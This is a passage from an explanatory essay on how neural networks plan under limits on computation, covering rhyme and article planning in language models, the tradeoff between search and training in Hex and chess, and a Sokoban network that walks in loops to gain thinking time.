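A representation of "accountant" could favour "an" directly because the two words often go together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the plan seems to work partly through separate features that favour one article or the other. The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. That is less plausible for the sentence about dogs, where the verb depends on a number the model has to calculate.

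The 14-billion-parameter threshold probably does not reflect a limit on depth. Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so their layers could use the plan once it was strong enough. When these models failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The task also requires about the shortest possible plan, since the model only has to prepare for the word after next.

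### How far ahead a rhyme reaches

A rhyming couplet allows a longer plan. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen recount that the researchers found a representation of the planned rhyme and altered it. The model then ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it, so the example meets both conditions over a distance of several words.

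Remembering to end a line with "rabbit" while writing the six words before it is less demanding than planning six moves in chess. The model needs to store only one goal, and each word gets its own forward pass, in which the model can retrieve that goal and choose a word that leads towards it. Many different lines could end in "rabbit", whereas a sacrifice in chess may work only if every later move is right.

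The Qwen-3 models planned much less. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end, it detected that the line was almost over, retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, and chose a word with that sound.

The researchers next suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted a rhyme from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each new line and compared the rest with the model's original line. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the new line should have made that rhyme easier to complete. The new lines were worded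 differently but did not make the rhyme easier to complete.

The largest models sometimes prepared a short phrase. For instance, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase containing the word. Larger models did this more often, but still rarely.

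Size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans its rhymes early. Ma and Rui could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in two larger models. A model can often rhyme successfully by looking up the rhyme sound at the last moment, which lets it write most of the line without a planned rhyme.

On a star graph, the network must identify the route before it writes its first move, so it can't leave that work to later passes. In a poem, later passes can repair much of what an early word failed to prepare for, so the limit on computation per pass creates less pressure during training to learn long plans.

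Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after simpler improvements run out, and that they learn it separately for each kind of task. The mechanism for choosing "an" was different from the one for rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen also think pretraining may weaken the incentive to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it. Bachmann and Nagarajan made a similar argument about the star graph. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so a poor early choice can spoil what follows. Hanna and Ameisen expect that this may encourage planning more than pretraining does.

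## Hex and chess: replacing search during play with training

A network that must move immediately has no time to search, but its developers can run searches in advance and train it on the results. In theory, this gets harder as situations become more varied. Board games are good for testing this because researchers can change the amount of search without changing the amount of training.

### How search trains the network that guides it

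AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Like Leela, it combines a neural network with a tree search.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, built a small chess program of this kind. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result found so far for the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. Suppose N is 36. A move with a probability of 0.6 that the search has tried 30 times gets a bonus of 0.17, while a move with a probability of 0.1 that it has tried twice gets 0.30. The search tries the second move next unless the first has a Q at least 0.13 higher. It therefore starts with the network's favourites but soon checks alternatives if they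 disappoint.

After several hundred visits, the program makes a move and records each option's share of the visits. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to those shares and its estimate of the winner closer to the game's actual result. Braun gives the example of a network that assigns a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move, and training raises the probability that the network gives the safer move before any search. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can find stronger moves to use in training.

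A single forward pass captures only part of what the search finds. Braun's network learned from searches of 300 to 600 visits per move, but without search it had an Elo rating of only 1,658. With 100 visits per move, it reached 2,456. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one in favor of the higher-rated player. The gains then shrank, with the next three tenfold increases in visits adding 469, 189 and 137 points.

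A network that imitates search isn't necessarily a reflex policy, as the signs of look-ahead in Leela suggest.

### An exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search during play in the board game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the number of layers, their width and the length of training. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training and rated them by playing them against each other. A program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the rating scale.

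On every board, strength followed an S-shaped curve as training computation increased. Networks started out playing no better than random, improved steadily, then levelled off near perfect play. In the middle of the curve, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, and doubling it added about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

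The players in these experiments searched 64 positions, or nodes, before each move. Jones then took networks trained on the 9×9 board and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. A one-node search uses the network's first output without looking ahead. Jones found that ten times more training could cut the computation needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one node.

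At this rate, cutting search by a factor of S requires training to grow by a factor of about S^0.85, because 15^0.85 is roughly 10:

| Search removed | Training needed |
|---|---|
| 15 nodes to 1 | 10 times as much |
| 64 nodes to 1 | 34 times as much |
| 512 nodes to 1 | 200 times as much |

The table is calculated as if every node took the same amount of compute, whereas Jones compared the best combinations of training and search across networks of different sizes. As a rough guide, a 9×9 player that trained for three hours and uses a 64-node search would need a little over four days of training to play as well without search. It would then run its network once per move instead of up to 64 times.

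Replacing search with longer training rarely reduces total computation. Suppose the original training consisted of a billion moves, each with a 64-node search. Training for 34 times as long adds 33 billion searched moves. Playing without search saves 63 of the 64 evaluations per move, so the player has to make about 34 billion moves before it has saved as much computation as the extra training used. If it makes fewer, the main benefit is a faster answer.

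Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less computation during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones proposed that the two differ because a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position the network might meet. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model illustrates a similar idea.

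In their model, however, each situation needs a completely different policy. Hex positions have a lot in common, so a change to the weights that improves the move in one position can improve moves in many others. Without this overlap, 34 times as much training would be far too little, because the 81 cells of a 9×9 board allow up to 3⁸¹ arrangements.

Jones measured how much training is needed to replace a given amount of search, but only on the 9×9 board, where perfect play was achievable. So the experiment doesn't show whether search is harder to replace on larger boards, which have more varied positions.

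### Copying a chess engine's judgement

Chess is a harder test because no program plays it perfectly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy Stockfish 16, an engine that searches. They took 530 million positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to score each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another.

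Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict the score of a move in a given position. To play, it scores every legal move in a separate forward pass and picks the best. These passes don't depend on each other, so they could all run at once, and the serial depth is that of a single pass.

The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, with the settings used to produce the training data, reached 2713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network rated lower against programs because humans resign lost games, whereas programs play on. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may take better advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

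In a tournament among programs, the network's Elo rating was 412 points below that of its teacher, Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% in games between them. The network also failed on 4.6% of puzzles, compared with 0.2% for Stockfish.

Larger networks narrowed the gap, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, and roughly doubling it from there added 40. At 40 points per doubling, matching Stockfish would take about ten more doublings, though each rating has a margin of error of about 15 points.

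More accurate training data and more layers didn't help much either. In tests with small networks, giving Stockfish ten times as long to score each move left the network's accuracy on puzzles about the same. With the number of parameters held fixed, accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The main difficulty therefore seems to be training the network to reproduce the search results, rather than the quality of those results.

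Ruoss and colleagues' training data recorded every position with a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether mate was three moves away or five. As a result, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so their player still used some search.

Replacing search with a large network isn't always the best way to meet a deadline. The 270-million-parameter network took 57 milliseconds per move. A version of Leela without search took about 4 milliseconds and was equally strong in the tournament. Leela with 400 search simulations took 116 milliseconds and was 559 points stronger than the large network. The highest-rated engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish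 and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from Lichess ratings.

### Copying the search itself

Training can also teach a model to carry out a search rather than reproduce its results. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared this with ordinary external search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model entirely on board-game data. Before choosing a move, the model writes out legal moves with an estimated value for each, so it uses many forward passes even when it doesn't search.

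In external search, a separate program explored the game tree and called the model to evaluate positions. This raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2923 to 2988 with 100 simulations and to 3209 with 2,000. Schultz and colleagues warn that these estimates rely on opponents' blitz ratings, even though the model with external search would be too slow to play blitz.

Search added more to weaker players:

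| Chess player | Without tree search | With tree search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun's network | 1,658 | 2,456 (100 simulations) | 798 |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 (400 simulations) | 693 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,858 (400 simulations) | 566 |
| Schultz and colleagues' model | 2,923 | 3,131 (500 simulations) | 208 |

The AlphaZero and Leela figures come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The other two rows use different scales, so their gains are only roughly comparable. This pattern would be expected if a better-trained player has already learned some of what search would find. But these studies didn't vary training and search together as Jones did, so they don't show how much extra training would replace a given amount of search in chess.

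Schultz and colleagues trained the model for internal search on written-out search trees with evaluations from Stockfish. The model then chose moves by writing its own trees, exploring up to four moves at each position and up to two moves deep. Larger trees made it stronger. In one position, the model initially rated the wrong move highest, but found the only winning move by writing out the search.

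This is learned search, but it doesn't help much with a tight deadline because the model has to write out the search tree before it moves. Training the model to copy the results of a search saves that time.

### Does the exchange rate hold elsewhere?

In language models, written reasoning serves a similar purpose to search during play. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as many operations used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a 25-fold difference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, close to Jones's 15.

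The resemblance may be partly a coincidence. More heavily trained models tend to be larger, so each token takes more computation, and the comparison mixes models with different designs. The rate also differs between tasks, as Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* had already found. The exchange also has limits, since in Ruiloba Portilla's data, gains from extra tokens eventually levelled off, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

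In Hex, ten times more training replaces 15 times as much search. Reinforcement learning seems to replace written reasoning at a much lower rate. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more reasoning, so ten times more training would replace only about three times as much reasoning.

Ord relied mainly on charts that OpenAI published without numbers on the computation axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data are limited and that a better training algorithm can more than double the rate of improvement. The difference from Hex may also come from the feedback, since AlphaZero's search gives the network a target for every move in a position, while reinforcement learning for language models often gives only one reward for a long chain of reasoning.

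The best way to train a model can also depend on how much computation it will use to answer questions. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Roberts, Cho and colleagues studied models that make several attempts at each question. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten succeeds. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same computation, and Roberts and colleagues found that this favours training much smaller models on much more text than usual. The attempts can run at the same time, so a time limit doesn't necessarily rule them out, but there must be a way to recognise the correct answer.

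Exchange rates can also look better when measured in arithmetic than in time. Braun trained a chess network 13 times smaller than its teacher. The small network needed 850 searches to play as well as the teacher did with 64, which took about the same amount of arithmetic. But in the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the small network could complete only 186, which left it 166 points weaker.

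### Rare and unfamiliar positions

Training replaces search least well in rare positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) ranked positions by how often they occurred in the games of networks trained with AlphaZero's method. The frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n. In Connect Four, the networks' estimates of who would win got steadily worse as positions became rarer.

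Rarer positions were easier to solve by search because they tended to come later in the game, when fewer moves remained. The networks were therefore least accurate without search in the positions that an exact search could solve fastest. In such a game, even a brief search in unfamiliar positions could prevent many mistakes.

Developers can partly make up for some positions being rare by choosing the training data. Ruoss and colleagues first trained a small network on chess positions that appeared as often as they did in human games, and it solved 49.9% of puzzles. Removing duplicates, so that common openings no longer dominated, raised this to 83.3%.

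A network doesn't need to have seen the exact position before. Schultz and colleagues found that virtually none of the positions their model met between moves 20 and 50 were in its training data. Bigger departures from ordinary chess hurt performance more. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, which keeps the rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start.

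Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to imitate Stockfish's moves. In Chess960, 99% of the network's moves were legal, but it placed fifth in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, down from third in standard chess. Against opponents on Lichess, its rating was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

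The network did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it finished last against versions of Stockfish adapted to the game. Those programs could search for good moves under the new rules, while the network still chose moves based on what it had learned from ordinary chess.

Developers can train for a change they know about in advance. Schultz and colleagues included Chess960 in their training data. Without tree search, their model was about as strong as Ruoss and colleagues' network in ordinary chess and 70 points stronger in Chess960.

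Under a latency limit, developers can therefore move computation from play into training when the network will face positions similar to ones they can prepare it for, and when it has enough capacity to learn what the search finds. This doesn't work when a good move depends on something new that appears only during play, as was probably the case with the sacrifices that Leela's network rejected. A network can still work out some unfamiliar positions by looking ahead within its forward pass, but only as far as its layers and training allow.

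## Sokoban: a network that wastes moves to gain thinking time

A network with memory can plan for longer than one forward pass, because it can move before finishing its plan and continue planning on the next turn. It can also gain time by making moves that achieve nothing. Researchers have found a network that does this in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, even though every move reduces its reward.

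In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and has to push four boxes onto four marked squares called targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. A badly placed box can also block the only route for another box. A typical solution takes about 30 moves, and one wrong push near the beginning can make the level unsolvable.

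### The network and its rewards

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. Their DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) network stores grids of numbers that match the layout of the board, and its layers update these grids before each move. The version called DRC(3,3) runs its three layers three times per move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. It keeps the grids for the next turn, so by its sixth move it can be following a plan that took 54 layers to compute.

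After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the same source. A network with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%. DRC(3,3) also did well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four.

A DRC network with nine separate layers solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of testing. An external tree search program guided by a smaller DRC network solved 94% of them but took 10 hours.

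Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) network for two billion steps to study its internal workings. It has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues had listed 2.04 million for the same design but later confirmed that some of their published counts were misprints.

The network gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. It faces two of the limits described earlier, a fixed cap of nine layers per move and a penalty for each extra move. The board doesn't change while the network computes, but the network has no action for staying in place.

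### What extra time does for the network

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network could use more time by making it stay still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these thinking steps, it kept processing the same picture of the board. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by a similar amount, 4.7 percentage points from about 77%. With these steps, the network newly solved 6.9% of all levels but newly failed 2.2%. It also solved 19% of all levels in fewer moves than it had without them, and 5% in more. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

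Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On the levels that the network solved only when given six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early without them. In one of these levels, the network without thinking time began by moving a box one square to the right. It then tried to take a second box to its target and blocked the path of a third. With time to think, it took the second box first, which left room for the other two.

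The benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, or 3.5% of the total. After about 200 million steps, the benefit held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was learning by itself when to take extra time, so it gained less from researchers forcing it to wait.

### A plan that reaches 50 moves ahead

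To read the network's plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which way a box will next leave each square. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of predicted moves that happen with the share of actual moves that the probe predicts, was 86%.

They then changed the network's activations so that the probe would read a different direction for a box. The network pushed the box in the new direction 49% of the time. Many failures came when the new push would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%, though three attempts also give more chances to succeed.

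A second probe predicted the player's own steps fairly well, with an F1 score of 72%. But changing the activations to match a different step altered the player's move only 7% of the time, or 21% when any alternative counted. The network therefore seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go and to work out the player's steps from that.

Bush and colleagues ran a stricter test on simpler levels. In 200 levels, the player could take a short route or a long one, and in another 200, a box could be pushed along a short route or a long one. They changed the network's activations to favour the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 99% of the player levels and 81% of the box levels. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 28% and 4% of them, respectively. The probes had therefore found information that could be used to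 steer the network through a whole level.

Bush and colleagues also tracked the plan over five thinking steps, during which the network ran its layers 15 times, and found that it predicted the network's later behavior with steadily increasing accuracy. The network's success rate also rises with thinking time, which suggests that the plan is improving as well as becoming more settled. Among copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, they found that those with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time.

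### Walking in circles

Even when it isn't forced to wait, the network sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to the square where it began without touching a box. The loop leaves the board unchanged, and the network loses 0.1 points for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels. Most began within the first five moves, when the plan is least complete and a bad push can do the most damage.

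If the network uses loops to finish its plans, its plans should be unusually poor when a loop begins and should improve quickly during the loop. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on hard levels by comparing each move in a loop with a move outside a loop at the same point in another level. They matched the moves this way because plans generally improve as a level goes on.

| Measure of the plan | Moves in loops | Other moves |
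|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in accuracy per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in length per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The plans improved about 60% faster in loops. Part of this difference may be because those plans started out worse and had more room to improve. The two groups also overlapped, so some loops may have been accidents.

Replacing the loops with thinking steps gives more direct evidence that they help mainly by giving the network more time to compute. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the loops in the first five moves. In another test, the researchers made the network stand still whenever it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 or more moves were the same as those it had originally made after the loop.

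Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with an action for doing nothing. The penalty was still 0.1 points for moving and between 0.05 and 0.1 for doing nothing. With a smaller penalty for doing nothing, the network did it more often and walked in loops less often. The combined number of these steps stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers describe performance as similar across these networks, but success rates varied from 70% to 60%, so the smaller penalty may have hurt performance somewhat.

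These experiments don't show that the network decides to stop and think. It may simply have no strong preference for any move while its plan is unfinished, and so wander until the plan is clearer. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the network was in a loop, it scored only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. If the network does decide to pace, a simple probe can detect little sign of that decision. Either way, the network uses the extra time it gains by wandering, and the penalty on moves did not eliminate this behavior.

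### When does a wasted move pay for itself?

Training should favour a wasted move if it raises the chance of solving the level enough to outweigh its penalty. In the simplest estimate, which counts only the 0.1-point penalty and the 10-point bonus for finishing, the move has to raise the chance of success by 0.1/10, or one percentage point.

When the network fails a level, it also misses the point for at least one box and keeps losing 0.1 points per step until the level ends at step 120. If a successful solution takes 30 moves, solving the level is worth at least 11 + 9 = 20 points more than failing, so raising the chance of solving it by half a percentage point is enough to make up for one wasted move.

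However, training also discounts future rewards. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 3%, so the bonus for finishing in 30 moves is worth only about 4 points at the start. A wasted move delays everything that follows. Let V be the total discounted reward the network can expect without the wasted move, and D the discounted difference between solving the level and failing. The wasted move breaks even if it raises the chance of success by

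(0.1 + 0.03V) / 0.97D.

Suppose the network has a 75% chance of solving a level in 30 moves, with boxes reaching their targets at moves 12, 18, 24 and 30. When it fails, it places the first three boxes at the same times but never the fourth, and the level runs to step 120. V is about 2.9 and D about 5.8, so a wasted move has to raise the chance of success by 3.3 percentage points.

The explicit penalty on moves has little effect on this threshold in this example. Guez and colleagues list a penalty of 0.01 points per step, a tenth of the one that Taufeeque and colleagues used, with the same discount. The smaller penalty leaves the threshold almost unchanged, at 3.5 points, because it reduces the points lost to failure as well as to wasted moves, and the discount still lowers the value of later rewards.

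Discounting may also help explain why reducing the penalty for doing nothing didn't lead the network to spend more time thinking. Halving the penalty lowers the threshold only from 3.3 to 2.4 points.

By this measure, thinking for six steps on every level would not be worthwhile. It would have to raise the chance of success by about 22 percentage points, but six thinking steps raised it by only 4.7 points on medium levels. The network already solves 99.3% of ordinary training levels, so extra thinking could add at most 0.7 points there.

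Pacing can still be worthwhile if the network does it only when the next push is risky, and the network does tend to pace when its plan is poor. If one more move reduces the risk of a fatal push from 20% to 15%, the benefit outweighs the loss from the extra move. Extra time can also shorten the solution, and a wasted move that saves a later one does very little net harm even if the chance of success stays the same. The 4.7-point gain also understates the value of thinking, because the forced steps partly replaced loops that the network would have made anyway. But these figures don't measure how much a typical loop helps, and some loops may do more harm than good.

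### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds its plan. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 grids, called channels. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of the plan, and named them path channels. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box on that square to the right.

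When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the success rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then copies it to a short-term one.

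The network builds its plan by marking a few squares next to each box and each target, then extending these marks into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It does this with small filters that update each square using the squares around it. One kind of filter continues a path in a straight line, while a weaker kind lets it turn. When a path from a box meets a path from a target, they form a complete route.

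The network benefits from more time because each filter carries information only one square. The plan can grow by several squares before each move, but it can't cross a large board at once. Its reach grows by a roughly fixed amount, whereas the graph networks described earlier could double their reach with each layer. Working from both ends does halve the distance each path has to cover.

The network can also drop a blocked path. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and the same filters that extend a path carry these values back along it. In one level, a path from the target went straight up at a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The negative values then spread back towards the junction, weakening the path until another route replaced it. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

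If two routes for the same box remain, they compete. At each square, a high value for one direction suppresses the values for the others, so a small lead soon becomes decisive. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

The same structures appeared in four more networks the researchers trained from different random starting points. In the main network, the competition between directions emerged after about 19 million training steps, within the 70 million steps in which thinking time became useful.

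Extra thinking time doesn't help the network with very long paths, because values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. This rarely matters on the small boards used in training. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved these corridors on boards up to 25 squares wide.

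### Is this search?

Search requires comparing candidate plans, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found few signs of such comparison in the network. They could read the network's estimate of its total future reward very accurately from its activations, but they found no separate estimates for candidate plans. They suspect that the overall estimate is little more than a count of the squares the player will step on.

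They also compared the network with A*, a standard search program that keeps a list of partial solutions and repeatedly extends the most promising one. If the network searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions. They found at most a weak relationship, which is evidence against a search like A* but doesn't rule out other kinds. Levels that needed more thinking steps did tend to have longer solutions, which makes sense if the network builds its plan a few squares at a time.

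Bush and colleagues, by contrast, compare the network's method to a search that runs in both directions at once. They base this on examples of plans read by their probes, in which the network extended several paths at once and dropped an attractive route for a longer one when the first turned out to be impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues later found filters that confirm much of this description.

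The later work also shows how the network chooses between routes. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly finished routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems to choose whichever route is closer to completion, with small differences in strength breaking ties. It usually ends up with the shorter route only because a short route takes less time to build.

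This counts as search in a limited sense. The network can hold two routes for a box at once, discard one that hits a wall and keep the stronger of those that remain. There is no evidence that it compares complete solutions for all four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, a decision that often determines whether a solution succeeds.

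They nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that searches with an internal objective. That conclusion depends on treating the values in the path channels as a score. Targets raise these values and obstacles lower them, as you would expect of a score. But the values don't account for the number of moves, even though training penalises every move.

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that time pressure would favour objectives that are quick to compute, and "take the first route that connects" is quick to compute. It usually gives the same answer as "take the shortest route", but the network doesn't have to measure the routes. The match with their prediction doesn't show that the penalty on moves caused the network to learn this rule, since a network built from these small filters might have learned it anyway. Training otherwise identical networks with different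 penalties would help settle the question.

### Memory in place of layers

If a network can spread its planning over several moves, it should need fewer layers for each move. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* by training Sokoban networks with and without memory between moves. They kept the total computation per move roughly constant and varied how much of it ran in sequence. Networks with fewer layers had more units working side by side in each layer.

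With the smallest amount of computation, the best network with memory had four layers, and the best one without memory had eight but performed much worse. With more computation, networks with memory stopped improving at two to four layers, while those without it were still improving at 16.

The researchers then used probes like those of Bush and colleagues to compare the plans of two networks with memory, one with two layers and one with four. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at the start of a level, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. The cap on computation per move was therefore less restrictive than the number of layers suggests.

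The advantage depends on the task. In Sokoban, a plan remains useful for many moves, and a player can often walk towards a box while still working out where to push it. Anokhin and colleagues expect less benefit when every step brings a new problem that needs an immediate answer. They also warn that deep networks with memory may be harder to train, which could partly explain why more layers didn't help.

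Earlier evidence from a network without memory supports their account. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on Sokoban and found that its activations also contained a long-range plan. But it had to work out the plan again before every move, so the plan did not improve as the level went on, and walking in a loop would not have helped. After two billion training steps, it solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for DRC(3,3).

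A network can also get more thinking time without wasting moves if its design lets it run for longer before each move. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer that repeats its layers until another round hardly changes its preferences among the possible moves. It solved about twice as many Sokoban levels as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many parameters.

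In the levels it solved, this network ran for more rounds when more pushes remained, and probes could predict its future pushes better after each round. It thus adjusted its thinking time to the difficulty of the position. The DRC network does the same by pacing, but this network's extra rounds used no moves and lost no reward.

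## A maze agent that pays for thinking in time

For the Sokoban network, an otherwise wasted move was worthwhile only if it improved the rest of the solution by more than the penalty for delay. Under rational metareasoning, an agent should apply the same test to every computation, continuing only while the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the penalty for delay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out this theory in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which treats each computation as an action that carries a penalty.

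Let Q(a) be the reward the agent now expects from action a, and Q′(a) the reward it will expect after carrying out computation c, which costs k. The value of the computation is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ Q′(a)] − maxₐ Q(a) − k,

where E is the average over the results the computation might have.

Suppose one route to a goal takes six moves, and another is equally likely to take four or ten. If the agent has to choose without knowing the second route's length, it should take the first, because the second takes seven moves on average. If it works out the length first, half the time it will learn that the second route takes four moves and choose it, and otherwise it will take the six-move route. The average falls to five moves, so the computation is worthwhile if it takes less time than one move. If the second route took either eight or ten moves, working out which wouldn't help, because the agent would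 take the first route anyway.

An agent can stop too early if it applies the formula to one computation at a time. Suppose the first route takes three moves and the second has two parts, each equally likely to take one move or four. If the agent checks one part and finds that it is short, the second route still averages 3.5 moves, so the agent would still choose the first. But checking both parts could reveal a two-move route. An exact calculation would have to evaluate whole sequences of computations, which can take more work than solving the original problem. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, note that one of the theory's founders eventually abandoned it for this reason. A trained network may avoid the difficulty by learning from experience when more computation tends to help.

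### Early penalties on computation

The first well-known attempts to train such networks added the cost of computation to the training loss, the error that training reduces. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves let a network repeat its computation several times for each input. At every repetition n, the network produces a halting value hₙ between 0 and 1, and it stops at the first step N where the running total reaches almost 1. The loss for each input is

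L + τ(N + R),

where L is the ordinary prediction error, τ is the price of computation and R is 1 minus the total of the halting values before the last step.

If the halting values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the network stops after three steps. R is 0.1, so the penalty is 3.1τ. Gradient descent can't directly reduce N, which changes only in whole steps, but it can reduce R by raising the earlier halting values. Once the first two reach 0.5 each, the network stops after two steps and the penalty falls to 2.5τ.

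Graves acknowledged that the results were quite sensitive to the time penalty, τ. If the penalty is too high, the network stops before it has solved the problem, and if it is too low, it does little to make the network stop. The right penalty depends on how much each step reduces the error, which developers usually don't know in advance.

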